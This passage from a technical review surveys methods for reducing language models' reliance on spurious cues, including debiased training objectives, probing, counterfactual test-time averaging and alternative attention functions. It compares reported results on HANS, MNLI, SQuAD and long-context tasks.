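Schwartz and Stanovsky also object that many correlations reflect common sense and world knowledge. People rely on this knowledge when a text leaves something unsaid, and a model that lost it would understand less. Schwartz and Stanovsky recommend giving models richer context, letting them decline to answer when the context isn't sufficient, and relying less on fine-tuning with large datasets.

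One reply is that hardly anyone needs complete balance. Gardner and colleagues' competency condition applies only to single features, so models can still learn from combinations of features in a dataset that satisfies it. Eisenstein's goal is narrower still, since it wouldn't require balancing words like "amazing". Partial measures can also work. Adding 405 inverted sentences to MNLI was enough to teach BERT that swapping a subject and object can change a sentence's meaning, although the dataset remained as unbalanced as before in almost every other respect.

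These replies weaken the argument against balancing, but in practice someone still has to decide which correlations to break, and the passives in HANS show that breaking one can easily create another. Less fine-tuning also didn't clearly improve results on new data in the question-answering comparison by Awadalla and colleagues.

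## Can a change to the training objective or to prediction remove reliance on cues?

Researchers can also leave a dataset as it is and change how a model learns from it. Most of these methods give more influence to minority examples, the few that contradict a cue. They have raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by up to about 10 points, usually while slightly lowering its accuracy on MNLI. However, ordinary fine-tuning with different software and more epochs has produced similar gains.

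### Product of experts

Two teams published nearly the same method in 2019: Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, and He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*. Both first train a cue model, a weak classifier that sees only features thought to be cues. For HANS, Clark and colleagues used features such as the share of the hypothesis's words that occur in the premise. They then freeze the cue model and train the main model (BERT, for example) on the combined prediction of the two:

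combined probability of a label ∝ main model's probability × cue model's probability

After training, they discard the cue model and use the main model alone.

Suppose there are two labels and the main model is undecided, so it gives the right label a probability of 0.5. If the cue model gives the right label 0.9, the combined probability is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

The example's contribution to the gradient is 1 minus the probability of the right label, so it shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1. If the cue model gives the right label a probability of only 0.1, the contribution grows to 0.9.

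With these numbers, the main model stops learning the cue because the examples that support it and those that contradict it have equal and opposite effects. Among 100 examples on which a well-calibrated cue model is 90% confident, 90 agree with the cue and 10 contradict it. The 90 push the main model towards the cue by a total of 90 × 0.1 = 9, and the 10 push it away by 10 × 0.9 = 9. In ordinary training, the same examples would push the undecided model towards the cue by (90 × 0.5) − (10 × 0.5) = 40.

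He and colleagues point out that the method fails when a cue is perfect, because a cue model that is certain and always right reduces the gradient to zero and the main model learns nothing. The method can work well when the cue is imperfect. He and colleagues put a label's name at the start of every SNLI hypothesis, which was reliable in training but random in the test. When 90% of the training examples carried the true label, ordinary models lost about 20 points of accuracy, while models trained with a hypothesis-only cue model lost at most about 5.

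The multiplication assumes that, once the label is known, the cue carries no information about the rest of the text. Clark and colleagues broke this assumption by adding a second token to MNLI hypotheses that showed whether the cue could be trusted. When it couldn't be, the main model learned to cancel the cue model's influence. Used alone, the main model then gave the label the cue suggested a probability of 22.5%, whereas an unbiased model would have given it 33%.

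Their remedy, the learned-mixin, raises the cue model's probability to a power g(x) that the main model sets for each example. This fixed the problem in the artificial data, but the main model can still set g(x) near zero and learn the cue itself. An added penalty discourages this. On SQuAD passages with a distracting sentence (AddSent), the learned-mixin with the penalty raised the F1 of a modified BiDAF from 42.5 to 51.8. Without the penalty, F1 was 42.3.

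### Other ways to change the training signal

Clark and colleagues also tried a simpler method, reweighting, which multiplies each example's loss by 1 minus the probability that the cue model gave to the right label. It works poorly when a cue only rules out a label. In another artificial dataset, the added token almost never matched the true label, so the cue model split its probability between the other two labels, and almost every example got about the same weight, 0.5. Reweighting raised accuracy from 68.1% to 70.4%, whereas product of experts reached 77.3%.

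Both methods weaken the signal from examples that fit the cue, although those examples may also teach something useful. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, kept them but made their targets less certain, a method they call confidence regularisation. They first train an ordinary "teacher" model. If the teacher gives label j a probability tⱼ, and the cue model gives the right label a probability β, the new target for label j is

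tⱼ^(1−β) / Σₖ tₖ^(1−β)

If the teacher gives the correct one of two labels a probability of 0.95, the target is 0.93 when β is 0.1 and 0.57 when β is 0.9. A new copy of the model learns from these softened targets, so pairs that can be labelled from the cue alone no longer train it to be confident.

Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation, 2019) replaces the average loss with the average loss of whichever group of examples is doing worst:

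minimise over θ: max over groups g of (average loss in g)

For Group DRO, one group might be the non-entailed pairs with complete word overlap. In the earlier worked example, a model that relied on a 98% reliable cue had an average loss of 0.098, but a loss of −ln 0.02, or about 3.9, on the exceptions. Group DRO would concentrate on those exceptions, provided the groups were labelled in the training data.

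*Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* finds minority examples, which go against a cue, without needing the cue to be specified in advance. An example counts as forgettable if a model gets it right and later wrong during training, or never gets it right at all. Training a simple bag-of-words model on MNLI produced 63,390 forgettable examples. Negation words appear in 31.5% of MNLI's contradictions and 10.4% of its other pairs, but in the forgettable set they appear in 9.9% of contradictions and 11.5% of other pairs. The usual link between word overlap and entailment was also reversed, so the set contained many minority examples.

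After BERT was fine-tuned on all of MNLI, further fine-tuning on the forgettable examples alone raised its HANS accuracy from 62.9% to 70.5%. Using an equal number of random examples instead gave 63.6%, so the choice of examples mattered, not just the extra training. On paraphrases, the same method raised PAWS accuracy from 34.5% to 48.8%, still below the majority baseline, and lowered QQP accuracy from 90.9% to 89.0%.

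Adversarial training doesn't single out any examples. It makes a tiny change δ to the vectors that represent the input words, chosen to do as much harm as possible, and trains the model to keep its prediction stable:

minimise over θ: loss(f(x), y) + α · max over δ of loss(f(x + δ), f(x))

In the version from *Targeted Adversarial Training for Natural Language Understanding* (Pereira, Liu and colleagues, 2021), the change pushes the model towards a particular wrong label, which is chosen more often if the model often makes that mistake. After training on MNLI, BERT's accuracy rose from 55.4% to 65.8% on HANS and from 43.2% to 60.6% on MedNLI, a medical dataset, but only from 80.1% to 81.0% on SNLI. The objective doesn't refer to word overlap, and an overall HANS score can't show whether the model relied less on overlap.

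### How the scores compare

Every model in this table is the smaller BERT, trained on MNLI. The figures are accuracy in percent, and the figure before each arrow is for ordinary fine-tuning. None of these studies tested Group DRO on HANS.

| Method | Source | Cue chosen in advance? | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Clark and colleagues | Yes | 84.2 → 83.5 | 62.4 → 69.2 |
| Product of experts, overlap cues | Clark and colleagues | Yes | 84.2 → 83.0 | 62.4 → 67.9 |
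| Learned-mixin | Clark and colleagues | Yes | 84.2 → 84.3 | 62.4 → 64.0 |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | Clark and colleagues | Yes | 84.2 → 84.0 | 62.4 → 66.2 |
| Product of experts, hypothesis-only cues | He and colleagues | Partly | 84.5 → 84.3 | 67.1 after |
| Confidence regularisation | Utama and colleagues | Yes | 84.3 → 84.3 | 61.1 → 69.1 |
| Retraining on forgettable examples | *Forgettable Examples* | No | 84.4 → 83.1 | 62.9 → 70.5 |
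| FreeLB (adversarial) | Pereira and colleagues | No | 84.5 → 85.4 | 55.4 → 62.0 |
| Targeted adversarial training | Pereira and colleagues | No | 84.5 → 86.2 | 55.4 → 65.8 |

The starting scores on HANS differ by more than 7 points, although the model and training data are nominally the same. Targeted adversarial training produces the largest gain, but its final score is only 3.4 points above that of Clark and colleagues' plain BERT.

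Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021) found an even larger difference in *Generalization in NLI*. Plain BERT averaged 54.0% on HANS with a standard training program and 69% with their own, after four epochs and across 16 runs. Its MNLI accuracy was about 84% both times. That 69% is as good as most of the debiased scores in the table, so a method's gain means little unless the same team trained the plain model with equal care.

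Training time is one possible confounder. He and colleagues trained plain BERT for four epochs and the debiased version for eight, because the debiased version learned more slowly, and Tu and colleagues had found that HANS accuracy keeps rising long after MNLI accuracy levels off. Another result from He and colleagues suggests that removing the cue doesn't fully explain the improvement. Debiasing with a hypothesis-only cue model, which can't measure overlap with the premise, raised BERT's F1 for detecting non-entailed lexical overlap pairs from 7.8 to 79.8. A cue model built from overlap features raised it only to 70.9, though it did better on the subsequence and constituent items.

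### The price of knowing the cue

Most of these methods need someone to identify the cue first. A limited model can sometimes do this instead, on the assumption that whatever it learns easily is a cue. But a bag-of-words model also learns useful things about meaning. When He and colleagues used one as the cue model, BERT lost 2.4 points on MNLI, while decomposable attention lost 15.9, probably because it can learn little beyond what a bag of words contains.

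Some loss of accuracy on the original test is expected, because the cue helps there. Confidence regularisation avoids this loss on MNLI, but it may also reduce reliance on the cue less. With a hypothesis-only cue model, it raised accuracy on MNLI's "hard" matched pairs from 76.8% to 78.3%, whereas product of experts reached 79.8% but lowered ordinary MNLI accuracy from 84.3% to 83.5%. The loss can be larger on other tasks. The 9.3-point gain on AddSent came with a drop from 80.6 to 75.9 F1 on ordinary SQuAD questions.

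Knowledge of the test also contributed to that gain. Clark and colleagues acknowledge choosing the strength of the penalty using the test sets, since they had no other data with a similar shift. They also made their cue model ignore pronouns and numbers because the distracting sentences never repeat the question's pronouns or numbers. Without this adjustment to the cue model, the gain was 5.8 points. Someone facing an unknown shift could not tune the penalty or adjust the cue model in this way.

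### Two successes and three failures

Bhargava and colleagues tried five ways to improve HANS scores after training on MNLI. Using larger models worked best. With their own training program, HANS accuracy rose from 69% for the smaller BERT to 77.8% for the larger one, and the larger RoBERTa reached 82.1%. Four even smaller versions of BERT all scored between 50% and 52.3%, so size helped only beyond a certain point.

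The other successful method was training on "hard" examples, those for which the model consistently gave the correct label a low probability. Trained on about a quarter of MNLI, the larger RoBERTa did well on both MNLI and HANS. Adding another 13% of the data undid the gain on HANS, and no such subset worked for the smaller BERT. A researcher would also need something like HANS to know when to stop.

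The three failures were:

- **Separate encoders.** One BERT read the premise and another read the hypothesis, with no attention between the sentences. With both encoders trainable, the smaller version scored 76.5% on MNLI and 51.3% on HANS.
- **Adapters.** These are small trainable layers inserted into a model whose other parameters stay fixed, in the hope of preserving its knowledge of language. The larger RoBERTa scored 75.9% on HANS with them and 80.0% with ordinary fine-tuning.
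- **HEX projection.** This removes from BERT's output whatever a simple word-based model can also represent. It reduced MNLI accuracy to 56.3% and left HANS at 50.6%.

Using separate encoders tests whether attention between sentences causes the overlap errors. Removing that attention didn't help, as with the tree-based SPINN in the original HANS experiment, although BERT still used attention within each sentence.

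### Is the cue still inside the model?

A model that scores better on HANS may no longer encode the cue, or it may only use the cue differently. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, trained a simple probing classifier to tell from BERT's output vector whether every word of the hypothesis also occurred in the premise. To measure how easily the classifier learned this, they used a compression score based on description length, an idea Lovering and colleagues also used. A higher score means that the cue is easier to extract.

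| Model | Compression | Probe accuracy (%) | Non-entailed HANS overlap pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained BERT | 1.9 | 77.4 | – |
| Fine-tuned on MNLI | 3.2 | 88.8 | 38.9 |
| Product of experts, chosen cues | 4.0 | 91.7 | 65.3 |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.6 | 92.3 | 53.2 |
| Focal loss, TinyBERT as cue model | 4.8 | 93.6 | 75.3 |

Focal loss is a form of reweighting. The debiased models made fewer overlap errors, but the overlap was easier to extract from their vectors. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) found the same for several cues in MNLI, SNLI and a fact-checking dataset. Of the methods it tested, only its own, DCT, made the cues harder to extract.

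Debiasing may still have worked despite this result, because BERT also seems to need information about shared words to recognise non-entailed pairs, as Bhaskar and colleagues found by removing attention heads. A probe shows what information a vector contains, but only an intervention can show whether the model uses it. Still, the probing result means that a better HANS score doesn't prove the cue has gone, and fine-tuning the model again on biased data might easily recover it.

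### Averaging predictions over edited inputs

Even if a model still relies on a cue, the cue's influence might cancel out at prediction time. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) edit the input without changing the trained model. They make one version of the text for each possible value of the cue, run the model on every version and average its predictions.

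In one of the two benchmarks, a model judges whether a solution to a maths problem is correct, and the cue is a sentence saying that the user thinks the solution is correct, thinks it is incorrect, or is unsure. Suppose a model gives a solution a 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6 probability of being correct with these three sentences. The average is 0.6 whichever opinion the user expressed. In the other benchmark, the model distinguishes attorneys from paralegals in short biographies, and the cue is the person's gender.

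With s for a value of the cue and x₍ₛ₎ for the text edited to have that value, the prediction is

Σₛ wₛ · model(x₍ₛ₎)

The weights wₛ add up to 1 and can either be equal or reflect the probability the language model assigns to each edited text. Matton and colleagues prove that weighting by probability can give the best possible prediction that ignores the cue, but only if the model's text probabilities match its training data and the edits change only the cue. Their procedure, Select-CTTA, uses unlabelled test data to check for signs that these conditions fail, and falls back on equal weights if it finds any.

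They tested six open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. For the fine-tuned versions, they tied the cue strongly to the label in training and reversed the relationship in the test. The scores below are AUROC averaged over the six models. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

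| Task and training | Plain model | Select-CTTA | Model trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, fine-tuned on text and label | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| Maths, fine-tuned on label only | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
| Maths, not fine-tuned | 0.113 | 0.609 | – |
| Occupation, fine-tuned on text and label | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| Occupation, fine-tuned on label only | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
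| Occupation, not fine-tuned | 0.762 | 0.792 | – |

The plain models mostly followed the user's opinion even without fine-tuning. Averaging removed most of this effect but couldn't make the models good at checking maths. After fine-tuning on the label only, Select-CTTA's accuracy on the maths task was 52.1%, barely better than guessing, compared with 71.5% after training on balanced data. In the occupation task, where the models could judge the rest of the text well, averaging brought their performance close to that of balanced training.

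When the cue still pointed to the right label, averaging lowered the AUROC of models fine-tuned on text and label from 0.961 to 0.725 on maths and from 0.988 to 0.921 on occupations. Before averaging, a user therefore has to know what the cue is, what values it can take and that it has become unreliable.

The method also needs a cue that can be changed without changing the correct label (in Eisenstein's terms, the label is invariant to the cue). An opinion added to a maths solution meets this requirement, but negation in an NLI hypothesis doesn't. Word overlap would also be difficult, because an editor would have to reword one of the sentences without changing its meaning.

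## Does replacing the softmax in attention help?

Researchers have tried replacing the softmax, which turns scores into attention weights, with several other functions. Some brought large gains on artificial tasks and very long texts, but hardly anyone has tested them on NLI or reading comprehension. The softmax can fail in two opposite ways, so a function that corrects one may make the other worse.

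### Saturation and dispersion

Suppose one token's score is higher than all the others by a gap Δ, and the others are equal. Among n tokens, the softmax gives the leading token a weight of

e^Δ / (e^Δ + n − 1)

| Gap | 10 tokens | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.997 | 0.97 | 0.75 |

In a short input, a large gap between the highest attention score and the others gives one token nearly all the weight, so the output hardly depends on the rest. This is called saturation, and it does harm when the answer depends on many tokens. In a long input, the same gap can leave the leading token with very little weight, because each of the other tokens takes a small share. This problem, called dispersion, does harm when the answer depends on a few tokens.

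Saturation also slows learning. If the leading token has weight a, a small change in its score changes that weight by a(1 − a) times as much. With 10 tokens, this factor is 0.12 when the leading score is 4 above the others and 0.003 when it is 8 above. An attention head that puts nearly all its weight on the wrong token therefore gets very little gradient to correct it, much as a network that has learned an easy cue gets little gradient to learn a better one.

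Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that dispersion is unavoidable if the input is long enough. Let δ be the difference between the highest and lowest scores. Every weight then lies between

e^(−δ) / n and e^δ / n

A Transformer with a fixed vocabulary can only produce attention scores within a fixed range, so every softmax weight approaches zero as the number of items grows. In one demonstration, a model with one attention head learned to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. The head put its weight on the right item at those sizes, but the weight spread out as the sets grew.

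How soon this matters depends on δ. Veličković and colleagues gave Google's language model Gemma 2B about 4,000 tokens of program code. Across its attention heads, δ averaged 5.7, so a typical head could give no token more than about 7% of the weight. But δ reached 14.8 in one head. If it stayed at that value, the head could still give one token half the weight in an input of about 2.6 million tokens. Some heads with a small δ may also not need to single out a token.

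An obvious remedy is to divide all the scores by a number called the temperature. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between scores, and as it approaches zero, the top-scoring token gets all the weight, however long the input is. Veličković and colleagues warn against doing this to a trained model, because on unfamiliar inputs the top score may belong to the wrong token. They propose adjusting the temperature to each input instead, which they call an ad hoc fix.

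Dispersion is an unlikely explanation for the failures on HANS. "The lawyer by the actor ran" has six words, and many MNLI sentences are longer. Saturation can happen in short inputs, so it is the better candidate.

### Scaled Signed Averaging

*SSA* (Naim, Bhar and colleagues, 2025) attributes failures on two artificial tasks to saturation. In the first, a model reads a list of numbers and judges whether every number is positive, or whether at least one is. In the second, it reads pairs of inputs and outputs from a linear function, f(x) = ax + b, and predicts the output for a new input. They trained small Transformers from scratch on lists of 11 to 40 items, with numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

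The models did well on new lists of the same kind but failed when a list contained one unusually large number. With a 70 in the list, an attention layer gave that number almost all the weight, and the model answered that every number was positive. The same model could still tell whether a large number on its own was positive or negative. The linear task had a similar problem. For f(x) = x and the inputs 100, −1.09, 0.78, 0.26 and 0.42, a model predicted −1.21, −0.28, 2.15, 0.96 and 0.65.

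The researchers removed parts of the network to locate the fault. Models with only attention layers learned the tasks about as well as complete Transformers and failed in the same way. Models with only feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, couldn't learn the tasks at all. The failure therefore doesn't require feed-forward layers, but the softmax isn't necessarily the cause, because an attention layer also has queries, keys and values that training has fitted to small numbers.

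Llama 3.1 8B, a larger language model from Meta that also uses the softmax, is a reason for doubt. After fine-tuning on the first task, it handled large numbers but still failed on longer lists. One difference is that the small models multiply a fixed vector by the number, so the vector for 70 is 70 times as long as the vector for 1, while Llama reads numbers as text. Words don't have sizes as numbers do, although Naim and colleagues point out that the vectors for different words can also differ in length.

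Their replacement, Scaled Signed Averaging (SSA), applies this function to each score x and then divides by the total, as the softmax does:

(1 + b|x|)^(sgn(x) n)

Here sgn(x) is 1 for a positive score and −1 for a negative one, and n is an exponent, not the number of tokens. The model can learn b and n for each attention head. For positive scores, the function grows like a power of x, much more slowly than the exponential in the softmax. The table shows both functions applied to the earlier example, where "dogs", "running" and "field" had scores of 2, 1 and 0, using b = 1 and n = 2.

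| Token | Softmax | SSA | Softmax, scores × 10 | SSA, scores × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 0.67 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| running | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| field | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With these settings, the weight on "dogs" would never exceed 0.8, however much all the scores were scaled up. SSA protects less when only one score grows, which is closer to what happens with one outsized number. If "dogs" had a score of 20 and the others stayed at 1 and 0, SSA would give it 0.99 of the weight. The other two tokens would share about 0.01, which is still far more than they would get from the softmax.

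Slower growth should also make dispersion worse. If one token scores 4 and 999 others score zero, SSA would give the leading token a weight of 0.02, compared with 0.05 for the softmax. But a trained model can learn different scores, and Naim and colleagues report that SSA reduced errors both on lists of up to 200 numbers and on lists with large numbers. It also did better than the softmax on linear functions with unusually large coefficients. They acknowledge that SSA still performs poorly when both the inputs and the functions are far from the training data.

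They also tried about a dozen alternatives on the linear task, including fixed and learned temperatures and combinations of functions. The softmax had a smaller error than any of these once the standard deviation of the coefficients was 2 or more. At a standard deviation of 10, its mean squared error was 45, compared with 78 for a learned temperature. If saturation were the whole problem, a higher temperature should have helped, because it narrows the gaps between scores.

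### Does flattening attention restore accuracy?

In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025), three of the same researchers, Naim, Bolte and Asher, trained Transformers to infer polynomials from examples in the prompt, with inputs and coefficients between −1 and 1. They then widened the range of the coefficients. The examples still determined each function exactly, and ordinary least-squares regression made no errors.

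The Transformers did very badly outside the training range, and none of the changes to attention fixed this. These are mean squared errors for linear functions, with the range of the test coefficients at the top:

| Model | −1 to 1 | −2 to 2 | −5 to 5 | −10 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
| Temperature 2, applied after training | 0.0002 | 0.06 | 4.20 | 29.99 |
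| Temperature 1,000,000, applied after training | 0.27 | 1.19 | 8.93 | 40.75 |
| Retrained without the final normalisation | 0.000004 | 0.03 | 5.11 | 35.98 |
| Trained on the range −5 to 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.61 |
| Trained on the range −10 to 10 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.49 |

Setting the temperature to a million made the attention weights practically equal and raised the error everywhere. New models trained with a higher temperature from the start, so that the rest of the network could adapt to it, failed in the same way, as did models with four other attention functions.

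The final normalisation rescales the last vector before the model computes its answer from it. This limits how large the predicted number can be, so the model must fail on functions with large enough values. Retraining the model without this step removed the limit but didn't prevent the errors. The limit has no direct counterpart in NLI, where the output is one of three labels.

Attention did become more concentrated on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers measured this with an effective context size,

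1 / Σ aⱼ²

where aⱼ is the weight on token j. It equals the number of tokens when the weights are equal and 1 when one token has all the weight. In the "dogs" example it is about 2. In the first layer of the model for linear functions, it fell to about 1.8 when the new input could be up to nine times as large as in training.

This doesn't prove that concentration caused the errors. The flattening experiments are evidence against that explanation, but they aren't decisive because they changed the coefficients, whereas the measurement of context size changed the new input. A cleaner test would flatten attention under the same shift that concentrated it.

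Another experiment shows that the failure doesn't require large numbers. Naim and colleagues trained a model on inputs between 0 and 1 and tested it between −1 and 0, where the numbers are no larger in magnitude, and the errors still rose sharply. The most effective change in the table was widening the range of the training data, which cut the error at the largest coefficients from 27.06 to 0.49 but increased the error on the original range.

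### Sparsemax, entmax and longer inputs

Sparse attention functions give some tokens a weight of exactly zero. One family, α-entmax, works as follows:

weight of token i = max(0, (α − 1)zᵢ − τ)^(1/(α−1))

Here zᵢ is the token's score, and τ is a threshold chosen so that the weights add up to 1. Any token with (α − 1)zᵢ below τ gets a weight of zero. As α approaches 1, the function becomes the softmax. When α = 2, the function is called sparsemax, which subtracts the threshold from each score and sets negative results to zero.

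For scores of 2, 1 and 0, α = 1.5 gives weights of 0.83, 0.17 and 0, while sparsemax gives 1, 0 and 0. The highest-scoring token gets all the weight once its gap over the next one reaches 1/(α − 1), which is 1 for sparsemax and 2 for α = 1.5, regardless of the number of tokens. In the example with a gap of 4 among 1,000 tokens, both functions would raise the highest-scoring token's weight from 0.05 to 1.

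Sparsemax and entmax can prevent dispersion, but they saturate sooner than the softmax. On the linear task from the SSA paper, when the coefficients had a standard deviation of 10, the error was 78 for sparsemax and 82 for entmax, compared with 45 for the softmax.

Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, tested entmax on longer inputs, where dispersion should be the main danger. They also noticed that it can become too sparse. In a longer input, the highest score tends to lie further above the rest just by chance, so fewer tokens pass the threshold. Their version, ASEntmax, multiplies the scores by

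δ + β(log n)^γ

before applying entmax. In this formula n is the number of tokens. The model computes β and γ from the text for each attention head, so a head can widen or narrow its focus as the input grows.

The researchers trained small models on inputs of 64 tokens and tested them on longer ones. In the recall task, a model must find the values that go with given keys. For the "needle" task, they trained larger models on ordinary text in contexts of 2,048 tokens and tested whether they could retrieve an item hidden in a long passage. The table shows accuracy in percent. SSMax keeps the softmax but scales its scores with the length of the input.

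| Task | Test length (tokens) | Softmax | SSMax | Entmax | ASEntmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 16,384 | 80.2 | 90.6 | 66.8 | 99.0 |
| Recall | 65,536 | 3.0 | 26.7 | 9.3 | 95.3 |
| Sorting | 128 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.3 | 100.0 |
| Sorting | 512 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Needle | about 16,000 | 0.8 | 75.2 | 1.2 | 97.4 |

Plain entmax did much better than the softmax at sorting but worse at recall until the inputs were extremely long. On the needle task, scaling the softmax helped far more than replacing it with plain entmax. Sparsity was therefore only part of ASEntmax's advantage, and adjusting the attention scores to the input length was at least as important on that task. The published results for copying and reversing a sequence are harder to use. Entmax has the same series of results on both tasks even though the test lengths differ, so one of the two rows may be a mistake.

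The kind of shift explains much of the two teams' disagreement about entmax. Naim and colleagues changed the size of the numbers, which can widen the gaps between scores, while Vasylenko and colleagues changed the number of tokens. But the teams also used different tasks, and the best results came from ASEntmax, which isn't among the functions that Naim and colleagues list. Running ASEntmax on lists with one outsized number would help to separate these explanations.

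The language-modelling results separate length from subject matter more clearly. Vasylenko and colleagues measured the perplexity of models trained on educational web pages. A perplexity of 20 means that a model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. On scientific papers from arXiv, cut to the training length of 2,048 tokens, perplexity was 17.10 with the softmax and 16.86 with ASEntmax. At about 16,000 tokens, it was 12.71 and 10.01. Both tests used new subject matter, but most of ASEntmax's advantage appeared only when the text was also longer than in training. On biomedical papers, the difference grew from 0.4 to 5.3 points as the text got longer.

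A simpler sparse method, top-k attention, keeps only the k highest scores. *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (Ram, Clarkson and colleagues, 2025) compared it with full attention on eight tasks involving structured languages. Top-k models often needed less training and did as well as full attention or better. Fixed patterns, such as attending only to nearby tokens, did not have this benefit. The paper's theoretical explanation is that the top scores lie closer together than the full set, which makes the softmax less sensitive to small changes in the scores.

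This benefit applies to test data from the same distribution as the training data and doesn't necessarily extend to longer inputs. In the recall task from Vasylenko and colleagues, the score of a top-k model with k = 32 fell from 100% to 6.2% when inputs became four times as long, while the softmax model stayed at 100%.

### Mixing softmax and sigmoid heads

With the softmax, a token can gain weight only if others lose it. A sigmoid removes this competition by giving each token a weight between 0 and 1 that doesn't depend on the other tokens' scores. Kang, Thukral and Kim (2026), in *Attention Function as an Intrinsic Inductive Bias*, used both functions in the same model. With t for the number of tokens available, the weight of a token with score z in a sigmoid head is

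1 / (1 + e^(−(z − log t))) = e^z / (e^z + t)

The right-hand form is almost the same as the softmax weight in the first calculation. A token with a score of 4 among 999 tokens with scores of zero again gets about 0.05, so the sigmoid doesn't prevent dispersion. It does change saturation, since a token with a score of zero among 10 tokens gets a weight of 0.09 however large another token's score is.

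Kang and colleagues trained language models with 124 million parameters on web pages, using 0, 3, 6, 9 or 12 sigmoid heads out of 12 in every layer. They repeated each training with five random seeds and then measured perplexity on 15 other kinds of text. These are some of the averages:

| Text | All softmax | Half and half | All sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (as in training) | 21.26 | 21.37 | 21.79 |
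| Tweets | 133.65 | 140.10 | 152.92 |
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 82.82 | 83.72 | 88.93 |
| News articles | 24.47 | 24.75 | 24.81 |
| Wikipedia | 44.68 | 43.95 | 41.25 |
| Biomedical papers | 64.29 | 60.51 | 47.24 |
| arXiv papers | 104.98 | 99.50 | 76.86 |

The sigmoid and softmax models differed by about half a point on web pages, but the sigmoid did better by 28 points on arXiv papers and the softmax by 19 points on tweets. Validation on the training distribution would have given little indication of either gap. Since the models differed only in their attention functions and the researchers repeated every training run, this is good evidence that the function can affect how well a model performs on new text.

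It is less clear why the softmax does better on some types of text and the sigmoid on others. Kang and colleagues suggest that the softmax suits short, informal text, where a few words carry most of the information, and that the sigmoid suits long, technical text, where relevant information is spread out. But the softmax did slightly better on news articles, which are neither short nor informal, and the sigmoid did better on a set of school maths problems, which are usually only a few sentences long. A single ordering of the 15 text types accounts for 78% of the variation in how they responded to the five mixtures, but the researchers interpreted that ordering after seeing the results.

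Mixing softmax and sigmoid was safer than using only one. An all-softmax or all-sigmoid model had the worst perplexity on 13 of the 15 text types. But the mixed models rarely matched the best result on technical text, so someone who knew what the new text would be like could do better with a single function.

On SST-2, Kang and colleagues measured how well the models predicted the words of the reviews, so the result is also not direct evidence about sentiment analysis. A model can improve at predicting words without getting better at telling praise from criticism.

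### Results on NLI and reading comprehension

The closest test of language understanding comes from the SSA paper. Naim and colleagues trained two 114-million-parameter language models on the same web text, one with the softmax and one with SSA, and tested both without any training on the tasks. CB is a small NLI dataset. In MultiRC, a model judges proposed answers to questions about a passage, and in ReCoRD it fills in a missing name. Scores are percent accuracy, except for ReCoRD, which uses F1.

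| Dataset | Softmax | SSA |
|---|---|---|
| CB | 14.3 | 46.4 |
| BoolQ | 37.8 | 56.2 |
| MultiRC | 42.8 | 43.5 |
| ReCoRD | 19.8 | 24.8 |

The two largest gains, on CB and BoolQ, are the hardest to interpret because the softmax model did worse than random guessing, which would get about 33% on CB and 50% on BoolQ. A model can score that low by giving nearly the same answer every time, if that answer is uncommon in the test set, so SSA may only have changed which answer the model gave most often. SSA's CB score also has a standard error of 6.7 points, and the difference on MultiRC is no larger than the standard error.

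SSA lowered perplexity by about 10% both on web text like the training data (from 21.86 to 19.73) and on Wikipedia (from 24.58 to 22.07). Perplexity was still about 12% higher on Wikipedia than on the web text, as it was without SSA, so SSA improved the language model overall but didn't reduce how much worse it does when the text changes. The comparison used only one model of each kind, so part of the difference could be luck.

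SSA also helped with grammar. The researchers trained small encoders on speech addressed to children and tested whether they scored correct sentences higher than incorrect ones. Averaged over 12 types of grammar test, accuracy was 69.7% with the softmax, 74.2% with SSA's exponent fixed at 1.5 and 71.4% with it fixed at 2. The lower exponent improved accuracy on 11 of the 12 types, and the higher one on eight. On the type with swapped arguments, the lower exponent raised accuracy from 83.3% to 92.0%.

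Better grammar wouldn't necessarily lead to better inference, since BERT probably had the grammatical information it needed for HANS and didn't use it.

None of these papers reports a direct test, which would pre-train two encoders that differ only in their attention function, fine-tune both on MNLI and compare them on HANS. The test would need many runs of each encoder, because HANS scores vary so much between otherwise identical runs. There is some reason to expect a modest result. SPINN, which has no attention, got the great majority of the non-entailed HANS pairs wrong, and changing the attention function would not add to the few MNLI examples that contradict the overlap rule.

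## Does guiding attention with outside knowledge or structure help?

Guiding attention helps most on tests of the knowledge or structure that the guidance supplies. Telling a model how words relate raised its accuracy by up to 25 points on SNLI sentences with one word changed, but training BERT to attend to the words that people consider decisive added only about one point on MNLI. Attention between pairs of tokens has helped on artificial sentences that recombine known words, although longer training and more varied data have helped more.

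### Word relations from WordNet

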